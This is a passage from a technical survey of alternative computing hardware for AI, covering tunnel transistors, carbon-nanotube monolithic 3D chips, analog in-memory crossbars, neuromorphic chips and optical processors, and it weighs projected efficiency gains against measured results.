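The transistor also has to charge the wire to the next gate. Nikonov and Young assumed features 15 nanometres across, which the industry's roadmap then expected in 2018, and a wire 300 nanometres long with a capacitance C_w of about 38 attofarads (38 × 10^-18 farads). Charging it adds 0.7 × C_w × V/I to the delay and C_w × V² to the energy.

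The next step is a NAND gate, a basic building block of digital logic. Its delay is 0.8 times the transistor's switching time plus the wire's delay, and its energy is 1.6 times the switching energy plus the wire's energy. Nikonov and Young then combined gates into a 32-bit adder, which can finish each bit only after it has the carry from the bit before. By their formulas, one addition takes 224 times as long as one NAND gate and uses 48 times as much energy.

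Multiplying the adder's energy by its delay gives the energy-delay product, for which lower is better. Finally, Nikonov and Young estimated the adder's area and calculated how many additions a square centimetre of chip could do each second. They reduced this throughput where necessary to keep the adders from giving off more than 10 watts per square centimetre.

The best new device was a tunnel transistor made from two semiconductors, indium arsenide and gallium antimonide:

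| | High-performance silicon | Tunnel transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.73 V | 0.4 V |
| On-current per micrometre of width | 1,805 µA | 500 µA |
| Transistor switching time | 0.25 ps | 0.33 ps |
| Transistor switching energy | 19.6 aJ | 3.9 aJ |
| Time for a 32-bit addition | 84 ps | 138 ps |
| Energy for a 32-bit addition | 2.48 fJ | 0.59 fJ |
| Energy-delay product | 208 fJ·ps | 81 fJ·ps |
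| Heat at full speed | 46.5 W/cm² | 5.1 W/cm² |
| Additions per second per cm², no power limit | 18.8 × 10^15 | 8.6 × 10^15 |
| The same, at no more than 10 W/cm² | 4.0 × 10^15 | 8.6 × 10^15 |

Without a power limit, silicon does 2.2 times as many additions as the tunnel transistor. With the limit, silicon runs at about a fifth of its full throughput, and the tunnel transistor does 2.1 times as many additions as silicon. None of the other 12 new devices beat high-performance silicon on this measure.

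Nikonov and Young called the limit of 10 watts per square centimetre somewhat arbitrary, and silicon wins if the limit is above about 21. An H100 uses 700 watts for a processor of about 8 square centimetres and the memory beside it, so real AI chips use far more than 10 watts per square centimetre. However, the benchmark's limit covers only the adders, not long wires or clock circuits.

### Inputs that nobody had measured

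The tunnel transistor's lead was barely larger than the benchmark's likely error. Nikonov and Young thought it would be presumptuous to expect accuracy better than a factor of two, though they hoped that comparisons between devices would be more reliable than the absolute figures. A uniform method removes errors that affect every device equally, but it cannot correct an input that is wrong for only one of them. The tunnel transistor's current could be such an input, because it came from simulation.

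If a real tunnel transistor passed only half the simulated current, its delay would double, its throughput would fall to 4.3 × 10^15 additions a second, and it would be only slightly ahead of silicon. At a third of the simulated current, it would drop from first place to fifth, behind silicon, a spin-wave device, a graphene tunnel transistor and a transistor with magnetic contacts.

Voltage matters even more because switching energy depends on its square. One candidate, the bilayer pseudospin transistor, is meant to switch current between two sheets of graphene. Its inventors expected the current to peak at 5 millivolts, but the simulations that Nikonov and Young used put the peak between 150 and 400 millivolts. Even 150 millivolts is 30 times the expected voltage, which means 900 times the switching energy if the capacitance is the same.

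Physicists also disagreed about whether that device could work. It needs electrons and holes (missing electrons, which act as positive charges) to pair up and condense into a shared quantum state. The original theory predicted this would happen above room temperature, but a later calculation put the limit far below 1 kelvin. Nikonov and Young ranked the device anyway because they assumed every candidate would work as intended and did not try to predict which ones factories could make.

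*Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (Pan and Naeemi, 2017) showed how better models can change how devices rank. In 2012, a device that steers electrons through a graphene junction had the highest throughput without a power limit, slightly above silicon's, but ranked tenth out of 15 with one. Pan and Naeemi traced the electrons' paths in more detail and found that reflections at the edges made the device harder to turn off, reducing the ratio between its on and off currents tenfold. A usable version would have to be larger and would use much more energy.

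Several tunnel transistors moved the other way because of new simulations and changes to their materials and structure. A newer simulation of one made of gallium nitride gave a much larger current at the same voltage than the older simulation had. Five years after the first uniform ranking, the positions of the best candidates still depended on modelled currents.

### Why the search moved to other circuits

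The test circuit in the 2015 round was a 32-bit arithmetic unit, which does more than add. Pan and Naeemi concluded that only a few devices could potentially beat CMOS on energy-delay product. Most of the others were slower and used more energy, and the spin-based ones were worse by orders of magnitude. Magnets turn slowly, and in the 2012 figures one spin-based gate took about 300 picoseconds to switch, about 1,200 times as long as a silicon transistor.

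The ranking also depends on how engineers arrange the circuit. Pan and Naeemi divided the adder into many short stages, which let it work on several additions at once but did not make any single addition faster. This design suits slow devices that use little power. Under the same 10-watt limit, most of the electronic devices and three of the spin-based ones then had higher throughput than high-performance silicon.

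Pan and Naeemi also tested a cellular neural network, a grid of simple cells that repeatedly adjust their states to the weighted signals of other cells. The network had to recall a stored pattern with 90% accuracy from an input with 10% noise. A single magnet can add up the incoming signals, while an analog transistor version needs an amplifier for every cell and every connection. In the simulations, some spin-based devices outperformed conventional CMOS.

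Changing the test makes sense because an adder doesn't use a magnet's ability to remember its state. But the new result is less useful for forecasting general computing costs. If a device is better only at pattern recall, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain according to how much of the work is pattern recall, and the device still has to be built. Nikonov and Young guessed that future chips would remain mostly CMOS, with a few other devices doing specialised jobs.

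### Why carbon nanotubes are promising and hard to use

Carbon nanotubes have come much closer to production than most of these devices. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. A nanotube transistor works like a silicon one, except that the current flows through nanotubes.

The surface atoms of thin silicon have unused bonds that disturb passing electrons. The wall of a nanotube has no unused bonds, so charge moves many times faster than in silicon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. The tube is also narrow enough for the gate to easily control the current along its whole length. Silicon needs a very thin channel for good control, and thinning the channel slows the electrons.

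Purity is the most obvious difficulty. A nanotube is either a semiconductor or a metal, depending on how its carbon sheet is rolled, and a metallic tube conducts whether the transistor's gate is on or off. If one tube in 10,000 is metallic and each transistor contains ten tubes, about one transistor in 1,000 will contain a metallic tube. A chip with 50 million logic gates, at four transistors per gate, would have about 200,000 of these faulty transistors.

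The tubes also have to lie in the right places. A stray tube can connect two points that should be separate, and uneven spacing gives some transistors more tubes than others, so their currents vary. The metal contacts touch only a tiny area of each tube, so their resistance can cancel much of the benefit of a fast channel, especially when the contacts shrink with the rest of the transistor.

Engineers have found ways around some of these faults. They can use the gates to turn off the semiconducting tubes, then burn out the metallic ones with a large current. They can also lay out circuits so that a misplaced tube does not change the logic. In 2013, Max Shulaker, Subhasish Mitra, Philip Wong and colleagues at Stanford built the first computer made entirely of nanotube transistors, as Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017) recounts. It had 178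 transistors. By 2017 the researchers had put more than two million on one chip, although over a million of those served as sensors.

Depositing the tubes was also too slow for a factory. In 2020, MIT reported that Shulaker, by then a professor there, and his colleagues had made the process more than 1,100 times faster. They made nanotube transistors on standard 200-millimetre wafers in two commercial facilities.

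### N3XT and its thousandfold forecast

The strongest argument for nanotubes is that factories can build with them at low temperatures. Making a layer of silicon transistors requires temperatures of up to 1,000 °C, which would destroy any finished circuits underneath. Nanotube transistors need less than 450 °C because the tubes can be grown elsewhere and transferred to the chip. A factory can therefore build layers of logic and memory directly on top of one another, a method called monolithic 3D integration. Chipmakers already stack finished silicon chips, but the vertical wires between those chips are micrometres apart. In a monolithic chip the wires can be about 100 nanometres apart, which leaves room for thousands of times as many.

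In *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing* (2015), Aly, Gao and colleagues proposed N3XT, a machine that would use this method. It would combine nanotube logic with dense layers of resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a bit as the electrical resistance of a thin film. They forecast a 1,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency for programs that process large amounts of data.

Later simulations by the same researchers gave similar numbers, but for energy-delay product, which is energy use multiplied by running time. The biggest gain, a factor of 1,971, was for a language model processing one input at a time. The simulated chip ran the model about 32 times faster and used about 62 times less energy, so the electricity cost would fall by a factor of about 62.

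Mitra, in *The N3XT 1,000×*, showed how the result changes with the spacing of the vertical wires and the quality of the transistors. The table gives the gain in energy-delay product over a conventional silicon chip with separate memory:

| Design | Language model, one input | AlexNet image classifier, 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wires 100 nm apart, nanotube logic throughout | 1,971 | 30 |
| Wires 1 µm apart | 102 | 23 |
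| Wires 5 µm apart | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Upper-layer transistors equal to silicon | 202 | 15 |
| Upper-layer transistors 100 times worse than silicon | 2 | 3.7 |

The thousandfold gain requires both very dense wiring and nanotube transistors with an energy-delay product about ten times better than silicon's. The tenfold figure comes from device models that the researchers calibrated on experiments. If the nanotube transistors in the upper layers were only as good as silicon, nine-tenths of the language model's gain would disappear.

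The gain depends just as much on the workload. On the conventional chip, the language model spent about 99% of its time waiting for memory, which left a lot of room for improvement. When the model processed 16 inputs at once, which is closer to how commercial operators serve their users, the gain fell from 1,971 to 388.

The baseline in the comparison was also a chip with ordinary separate memory. Today's AI chips have high-bandwidth memory in the same package, which improved on that baseline by up to a factor of three in the same simulations. Against such a chip, N3XT's best case would be closer to 650 than to 1,971.

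RRAM also wears out when it is rewritten too often. Mitra's group developed ENDURER, which moves data around so that no cell receives too many writes. Mitra reported a ten-year lifetime with ENDURER in a test of continuous inference. Inference wears RRAM less than training does because the weights stay fixed instead of changing constantly.

### DARPA's fiftyfold goal and the SkyWater chip

In 2018 the US defence research agency, DARPA, began funding an attempt to bring the technology into a factory. Shulaker, Mitra and Wong took part. SkyWater, the American contract chipmaker that was to make the chips, puts the programme at $61 million. The goal, according to DARPA's *3DSoC*, was to beat leading-edge chips by more than 50 times while using an old manufacturing process.

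The old process was SkyWater's 90-nanometre process, last state of the art in 2004, and the new chips were meant to beat 7-nanometre silicon. StatNano (2019) lists the other targets, which the team was to meet within three and a half years. A chip was to have 50 million logic gates and 4 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at four bits per weight. Its vertical connections, nine million per square millimetre, were to carry 50 terabits a second at less than 2 picojoules per bit.

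At nine million per square millimetre, the connections would be about a third of a micrometre apart. That is between the spacings for which the N3XT simulations gave gains of 102 and 1,971 times on the language model, so the wiring target was consistent with a large gain on that kind of task. The bandwidth would be about 6 terabytes a second, twice that of an H100.

A 90-nanometre design started far behind newer silicon chips, however. At a doubling every 2.7 years, silicon's energy efficiency rose by a factor of about 47 between 2004 and 2019. To be 50 times as efficient as the newer chips, the 90-nanometre design would therefore have to be about 2,300 times as efficient as a flat chip from its own generation. This calculation overstates the gain needed for programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, but the figure for programs limited by arithmetic shows how implausible a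 general fiftyfold gain was.

In July 2019 Shulaker showed SkyWater's first wafer, with one layer of nanotube transistors and one of RRAM. By August 2020 the team had demonstrated a small memory and a simple processor core, according to I-Connect007's *SkyWater and MIT Begin Second Phase of DARPA-funded 3DSoC Program* (2020). The team had also developed a design kit so that outside customers could plan their own chips.

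The performance result came in December 2025, almost four years after the planned end of the programme. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes a chip made at SkyWater in a 90/130-nanometre process, with nanotube transistors and RRAM above silicon logic. Compared with a version of the same area and delay that had only silicon transistors and RRAM, the chip had four times the memory read bandwidth and did four times as much computing.

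The researchers attribute much of that gain to where the transistors are placed. Each memory cell needs a transistor to select it, and silicon transistors take up the surface under the memory. Nanotube transistors can sit above the silicon, which leaves room underneath for more sense amplifiers, the circuits that read the cells, so the chip can read more cells at once. The nanotube transistors only had to match silicon ones in this job, and the researchers describe their performance with RRAM as comparable.

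Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) announces "order-of-magnitude speed gains", but the hardware tests showed a fourfold gain. The larger figure comes from simulations of chips with more layers, which reached up to 12 times the performance of flat chips on AI workloads. The announcement also describes a path to gains of 100 to 1,000 times in energy-delay product, but nobody has measured gains of that size.

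| Source of the figure | Gain | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aly and colleagues, 2015 | 1,000× energy efficiency | Conventional systems | Simulation |
| DARPA's programme, begun in 2018 | More than 50× performance | Leading-edge silicon | Target |
| SkyWater chip, 2025 | 4× bandwidth and throughput | Silicon with RRAM, same area | Hardware |
| Taller versions, 2025 | Up to 12× | Flat chips | Simulation |
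| Later versions, 2025 | 100–1,000× energy-delay product | Flat chips | Projection |

The fourfold result shows that the stacking works in a commercial factory and improves a real circuit, which is more than most beyond-CMOS devices have achieved. It does not test DARPA's goal, because the comparison was not with 7-nanometre silicon. The effect on cost is still unclear. If the extra layers doubled the price of a finished chip, a fourfold gain in throughput would be a twofold gain per dollar of hardware.

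Shulaker argued in 2019 that decades of improvement remained, because the same method could move from 90 nanometres to 65 and then to newer processes. That is plausible for the gain from placing memory above logic, which shortens the wires at any feature size. But the simulated gain from better transistors requires nanotube transistors to outperform much smaller silicon ones, and the contact and variation problems get harder as transistors shrink.

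### Two-dimensional semiconductors

Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide form sheets about three atoms thick. Like nanotubes, they have no dangling bonds on their surfaces. Electrons still move well through them at thicknesses below a nanometre, as Eric Pop of Stanford reported at a workshop described by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Silicon performs poorly when it is that thin. A flat sheet also avoids the problem of lining up thousands of separate tubes.

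In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from molybdenum disulfide. It had about 5,900 transistors and ran at 1 kilohertz. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than 13 million times as many, and runs at nearly 2 gigahertz, almost two million times as fast. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had only 2,300 transistors but ran at 740 kilohertz. The Fudan processor provides no evidence yet of an advantage over silicon, though a first prototype's clock speed is a poor guide to what a material can eventually do.

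Work on manufacturing is closer to current silicon dimensions. A paper from imec, listed in VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE SYMPOSIUM ON VLSI TECHNOLOGY IMAGES AND CAPTIONS* (2026), reports both the n-type and p-type transistors that CMOS needs, made with two-dimensional channels at a pitch of 50 nanometres in a factory that processes 300-millimetre wafers. At the same conference, Samsung presented stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, so conventional chipmaking is also starting to build upwards.

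## Analog computing inside memory

The N3XT designs shorten the distance between memory and logic. Analog in-memory computing removes that distance for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. It multiplies inside the memory array that stores the weights, so they don't have to move.

### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of row and column wires with a small resistor at each crossing. The resistors are memristive devices, meaning that electrical pulses can change their resistance and the new value remains when the power is off. In RRAM, the pulses form or break conducting filaments in a thin film. In phase-change memory, the pulses switch a spot of material between a crystal that conducts well and a glass that conducts badly.

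Each device stores a weight as its conductance G, the inverse of its resistance. The inputs arrive as voltages V on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is G × V, so the device multiplies its weight by the input. The currents from all the devices on a column flow into the same wire and add up:

I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + ...

Here is a 2 × 2 crossbar with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA):

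| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 2 µS × 0.1 V = 0.2 µA | 1 µS × 0.1 V = 0.1 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 3 µS × 0.2 V = 0.6 µA | 4 µS × 0.2 V = 0.8 µA |
| Column current | 0.8 µA | 0.9 µA |

The two column currents are the product of the matrix and the input vector. Conductance cannot be negative, so chips represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

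All the devices work at once, so a 256 × 256 array does 65,536 multiplications in one step, with only 256 inputs and 256 outputs. The weights never move, so the crossbar avoids fetching them from memory, which takes a digital chip about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic. This is why engineers expect large gains. The energy saving is much smaller compared with a digital chip that uses each fetched weight for many users or keeps its weights on the chip.

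### Why precision is expensive

Two devices that receive the same pulse end up with different conductances, so a chip has to write its weights by trial and error. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes the procedure for HERMES, an IBM research chip. The chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance and adjusts the next pulse, making up to 30 attempts. Judging by the pulse lengths, one attempt takes about 0.9 microseconds, so a device that needs all 30 takes about 27. Multiplying by all 65,536 weights in a core takes only about 0.5 microseconds, so crossbars suit weights that rarely change.

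The weights also change by themselves. The conductance of a phase-change device drifts with time t as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

If the drift exponent ν is 0.05, for example, a device loses 37% of its conductance between one minute and one week after writing. A chip can correct for this by scaling up all its outputs by the same factor, but ν varies between devices. A device with ν = 0.06 loses 42%, so its contribution is still about 9% too low after a correction based on ν = 0.05.

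Every reading also contains random noise. Longer columns reduce the noise relative to the signal, because when N currents add up, the signal can grow N-fold while independent noise grows only as the square root of N. But longer wires have more resistance, so the devices at the far end receive too little voltage.

The rest of the computer is digital, so a crossbar needs digital-to-analog converters (DACs) at its inputs and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) at its outputs. Some chips represent a number by the length of a pulse. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM chip in which an 8-bit input takes up to 255 nanoseconds. A ninth bit would roughly double that, to 511 nanoseconds.

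Converters that work with voltages can need even more energy for each added bit. Each bit halves the voltage step that the converter must distinguish, so the noise has to halve too. The mean square noise voltage on a capacitor of capacitance C is kT/C, so halving the noise voltage takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. Where thermal noise sets the limit, going from 8 bits to 12 multiplies the energy by 256. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can have 20 bits, so designers discard the lowest bits and accept some error.

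### The 30,000-fold projection

The best-known forecast for this technology came from Gokmen and Vlasov at IBM. In *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2016), they proposed a "resistive processing unit", a memristive device designed for learning, and projected that a chip full of these devices could train large networks about 30,000 times faster than a leading microprocessor.

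Training repeats three steps. The network processes an example, sends the errors back through the same weights, and adjusts each weight. A crossbar can do the second step if the voltages go in on the columns and the currents come out on the rows. The third step is harder because every device needs a different change. The weight at row i and column j must change in proportion to x_i × δ_j, the input on its row times the error on its column.

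Gokmen and Vlasov solved this by turning each x and each δ into a train of random pulses, with more pulses for larger numbers. A device changes its conductance by one small step only when a pulse on its row coincides with one on its column. The chance of a coincidence is the product of the two pulse rates, so the average change is proportional to x_i × δ_j. All the devices update at the same time. In simulation, trains of ten pulses worked as well as exact multiplication.

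This scheme requires unusual devices, each with about 1,000 levels and with upward and downward steps of equal size. If upward steps are 5% larger, a weight that receives equal numbers of both drifts upward when it should stay the same. Circuits around the array can correct an imbalance that all devices share, but correcting each device separately would eliminate the speed advantage. Gokmen and Vlasov therefore allowed only 2% variation between devices. Phase-change memory is far from meeting the requirement for matched steps, because its conductance can increase gradually but can't decrease gradually.

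They also assumed arrays of 4,096 × 4,096 devices. One array would do 16.8 million multiplications and as many additions in 80 nanoseconds, or 419 trillion operations a second, and 50 such tiles would reach 21,000 trillion. Large arrays also spread the energy of each analog-to-digital conversion over more multiplications. By their figures, a 9-bit conversion takes about 19 picojoules, which is 5 femtojoules per multiplication in a column of 4,096 devices but 75 in a column of 256. The converters would still use half of each tile's 2 watts.

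Arrays that large need devices with very high resistance, about 24 megaohms on average, to keep the voltage loss along the wires small. The loss grows with the square of the array's width. If the devices had a hundredth of that resistance and the wires were the same, the array could be only about 410 devices wide and would do a hundredth as many operations at a time.

The comparison machine mattered at least as much. It was a 12-core IBM Power8 processor, although researchers already trained neural networks on GPUs:

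| Compared with | Trillion operations per second | Lead of the 21,000-trillion design |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Power8 processor | 0.676 | 31,000× |
| Nvidia Tesla K40 GPU | 4.3 | 4,900× |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit peak | about 1,000 | 21× |

Gokmen and Vlasov listed the speeds of the K40 and the Power8 in the same table, so readers could calculate the smaller ratio. They also included two less favourable designs, with gains of 7,400 and 620 times over the Power8. The H100 came out six years later and owes part of its speed to lower precision, but the resistive design also used low precision.

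All the evidence for the devices' requirements came from simulations of one network, which had about 235,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. The projected chip would hold 840 million weights. A follow-up, *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2017), repeated the 30,000-fold figure but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the same device specifications would be enough for other kinds of network.

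Later expectations were lower. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog training could be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs, whereas Gokmen and Vlasov's best design was 4,700 times as efficient as the K40. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, observe that training has received less attention than inference. Existing methods either add up the weight changes digitally, which limits the speedup, or need reference devices with almost perfectly set conductances. Their two new algorithms remove the need for such precision, but requirements for noise, symmetry, retention and endurance still ruled out many materials eight years after the original proposal.

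### What the fabricated chips achieved

The large chips that companies have built run networks trained elsewhere. HERMES has 64 cores and room for 4.2 million weights. Its peak efficiency is 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in its more accurate mode. Le Gallo and colleagues used only the more accurate mode in their experiments.

A complete network layer is even less efficient. One step of HERMES's image-captioning network uses 5.24 microjoules, including digital processing. The whole network has 4.08 million weights, so a step involves at most 8.2 million operations, which gives no more than 1.6 trillion operations per joule.

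*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* lists the H100 at 5.65 trillion operations per joule. This is a peak figure for 8-bit operations in networks where half the weights are zero. Without that assumption, the peak is about 2.8 trillion. HERMES in its accurate mode roughly matches this lower peak, with transistors several generations older. HERMES also keeps its weights on the chip, while the H100 falls far below its peak when it waits for memory.

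The analog weights are only as precise as digital weights of three to four bits. Le Gallo and colleagues added artificial noise during training to make their networks more tolerant of this imprecision. HERMES then classified 92.81% of a standard set of small images correctly, compared with 93.67% for software.

Ambrogio and colleagues ran a much larger network, a speech recogniser with 45 million weights spread over five chips. It got 9.26% of words wrong, compared with 7.45% for the software version. In an earlier run, a week of drift had added 0.4 percentage points to the error rate. The network had no special training for analog hardware, which made this a fairly demanding test.

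In the same experiment, efficiency falls from tile to chip to complete system. An analog tile by itself peaks at 20 trillion operations per joule, the best of the five chips sustained 12.4 trillion, and the estimate for a complete system is 6.9 trillion. The system figure is partly simulated because the chips had no digital processors and a host computer did that work. It is still a large gain, at 14 times the efficiency of the best published result on the same benchmark, but an earlier simulation of this type of machine had predicted 40 to 140 times the efficiency of leading GPUs.

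| | Gokmen and Vlasov's best design | HERMES | IBM's speech chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Training | Inference | Inference |
| Evidence | Simulation and calculation | Measured | Measured, with system efficiency partly simulated |
| Devices per array | 4,096 × 4,096 | 256 × 256 cells of four devices | 512 × 2,048 |
| Weights | 840 million | 4.2 million | 45 million on five chips |
| Trillion operations per joule | 84 | 2.5 accurate, 9.8 fast | 6.9 for the system |

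RRAM chips have reached a similar stage. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* describes NeuRRAM, a chip with 48 cores that uses 2.3 times less energy than comparable digital hardware and recognises spoken commands with 84.7% accuracy.

Capacity is a serious obstacle for language models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would need about 1,900 HERMES chips, or roughly 450 of the speech chips at their densest setting. An owner could spread the cost over many users, but would have to buy all the chips before serving the first.

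### Analog attention

Attention is another problem for running language models on crossbars. During attention, a model compares the current token with earlier ones, whose data it keeps in the key-value cache. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains that because this data changes with every token, the hardware has to keep writing new values instead of programming them once. Memristive devices are too slow for this and wear out.

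Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, propose gain cells instead. A gain cell stores a value as charge on a capacitor. It is quick to write and does not wear out in the same way. The charge leaks in milliseconds, but the cache needs each value only for a limited time. To avoid ordinary ADCs, the design passes results from one array to the next as pulses and measures their length at the end.

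Nobody has built the chip, but Leroux and colleagues simulated its circuits and estimated that attention would run 100 times faster than on an H100 and use 70,000 times less energy. In simulation, a model the size of GPT-2 with three-bit stored values averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests after some retraining. The public GPT-2 scored 43.0%, and a model run in ordinary software with the same training scored 41.5%.

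Their energy breakdown for one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) shows what a better analog device could add:

| Part | Energy per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays and the circuits that read them | 1,820 pJ | 30% |
| DACs | 330 pJ | 5% |
| Digital control and routing | 4,000 pJ | 65% |

If the arrays use 30% of the unit's energy (f = 0.30), then by Amdahl's law, cutting their energy use to a tenth would make the whole unit 1.37 times as efficient. Cutting it to zero would make the unit 1.43 times as efficient.

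The figure of 70,000 also depends on a task that doesn't suit the GPU. Twelve heads would use about 73 nanojoules per token, so the H100 must have used 70,000 times that, or about 5 millijoules. Reading the same cache from main memory at 16 bits would take about 0.13 millijoules, assuming 5 picojoules per bit. This 40-fold difference probably arises mostly because processing a single token of a small model leaves a very large GPU almost idle. The advantage over a busy GPU might be nearer 2,000.

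Attention is also only part of the work. With one user and a context of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's attention cache makes up about 13% of the data that a GPU reads for each token, and the weights make up the rest. If efficiency depends mainly on memory reads, eliminating the cache reads would make the model 1.15 times as efficient. For the Llama 3 model at 128,000 tokens, the factor would be about 2.1. It would be higher with many users, because they share the weights but not the caches.

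### Circuits that solve equations

A crossbar can also find the voltages that produce a known set of currents. In the 2 × 2 example, if only the currents of 0.8 and 0.9 µA are known, amplifiers in a feedback loop can adjust the row voltages until the column currents match. The circuit settles at 0.1 and 0.2 volts, which solves the matrix equation Ax = b without the steps of a digital algorithm.

An analog answer is usually accurate to about 1%. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes two ways to improve it. Bit slicing divides each number among several arrays that hold a few bits each. Iterative refinement starts with a rough solution x₀ to the equation Ax = b, calculates the remaining error b − Ax₀ more precisely, solves the equation again with that error in place of b, and adds the result to x₀. If every solve is accurate to 1%, four of them could in principle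 reduce the error to one part in 100 million, as long as the multiplications in between are precise enough.

In October 2025, a Peking University team led by Sun Zhong reported an accuracy of about one part in ten million. The Chinese company Anatrix has since put the team's technology on a chip, the AX100. The chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds in tests, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (张, 2026) adds that the chip used about 80 milliwatts, which comes to at most about 8 nanojoules per solve.

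That article's title claims a thousandfold speedup. The company's own evaluation, for 128 × 128 matrices from wireless networks, gives 20 to 207 times the throughput and 28 to 61 times the energy efficiency of digital chips and GPUs. The 100-nanosecond figure is for a single solve, so a task that needs refinement would take longer. Anatrix also tested a training method that solves an equation at each update, and reports that it cut the resources needed for updates by 92% and 56% in two models, each with fewer than 3 million parameters.

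Other recent results come from equally specialised tasks. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a phase-change chip for modelling brain structures. The GPU in the comparison is an A100, released in 2020. The chip uses the drift of its devices to set the step size of a calculation. *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (刁, 2026) reports speeds 50 to 478 times the A100's, but only 3.8 to 36 times those of dedicated accelerators. Much of the gain over the A100 probably comes from specialisation, which digital chips can also exploit.

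In December 2026, researchers in Hong Kong and Zhejiang reported a 96-variable memristor chip that divides a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) notes that the fastest result, one microsecond, came from a simulation of a larger circuit.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's organisation by spreading memory among many small cores, each of which simulates a group of neurons. In most designs, a neuron sends a signal, called a spike, only when its internal state crosses a threshold, so inactive neurons use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2 does this with ordinary digital circuits, and the company's 2024 Hala Point system combines 1,152 of these chips. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts Loihi 2 at 15 trillion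 operations per joule and finds the best uses in robots and sensors, where inputs change little from moment to moment and power is scarce. For example, researchers have used a Loihi chip to steer a small drone.

These advantages mostly do not carry over to large language models. A standard model uses nearly all its weights for every token, so few neurons can stay inactive. Spiking networks are also hard to train. Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic hardware is not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. *Neuromorphic Computing* projects that analog and neuromorphic systems could become 10 to 100 times as efficient as 2020 silicon over the next 10 to 20 years. If silicon's efficiency improved by 34% a year, though, it would rise 10-fold in 8 years and 100-fold in 16.

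IBM's NorthPole has had more success with language models, but it is a digital chip without spikes. It places memory beside its arithmetic circuits and keeps all the weights there. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards and produced each token in under a millisecond. At four bits per weight, each card held about 94 megabytes of the model, so a trillion-parameter model would need more than 5,000 cards.

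## Optical processors

An optical processor can add beams of light in a shared channel, just as a crossbar adds electric currents in a shared wire. Both are analog machines that multiply matrices and leave most other work to digital chips. Designers of optical processors expect them to run at higher clock speeds than electronics allows, and to use less and less energy per multiplication as matrices get larger.

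### How light multiplies and adds

Many designs use Mach-Zehnder interferometers. An interferometer splits a beam into two arms, uses a voltage to delay the light in one of them, and recombines the two. If the arms end up with a phase difference of Δθ, the intensity of the light that comes out is

I_out = I_in × cos²(Δθ/2)

All the light gets through when Δθ is 0, none when it is π, and the voltage can set any fraction in between.

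*LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that multiplies numbers by dimming light. To multiply 0.5 by 0.2, it sends light through a modulator that passes half of it and then through another that passes a fifth, so 10% comes out. Another pair of modulators can multiply 0.4 by 0.5 at the same time, using light of a different wavelength, and pass 20%. A detector that receives both beams measures their total power, which is 30% of what each beam started with, or 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5.

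Light intensity cannot be negative, so a processor that computes with intensity has to split signed numbers into positive and negative parts. One multiplication can then become four. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, estimate that this raises hardware and energy needs by a factor of two to four.

Designs differ mainly in how they hold the weights. In an interferometer mesh, each interferometer mixes two neighbouring beams, and passing through the whole mesh multiplies the light by a matrix. A computer must first work out the phase setting of every interferometer, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix. A mesh is therefore suited to fixed weights but not to attention, where both matrices depend on the tokens. Weight banks use tiny ring-shaped channels, each removing an adjustable share of one wavelength. A third family, the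 time-multiplexed crossbar, feeds both matrices in through fast modulators, so it can handle attention.

Optical channels have an advantage over ordinary chip wires because a wire's resistance and capacitance slow long connections disproportionately, while an optical channel's delay depends only on its length. The speed of light itself brings little benefit. Zhu and colleagues point out that light in a silicon channel travels at 30 to 50% of its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line.

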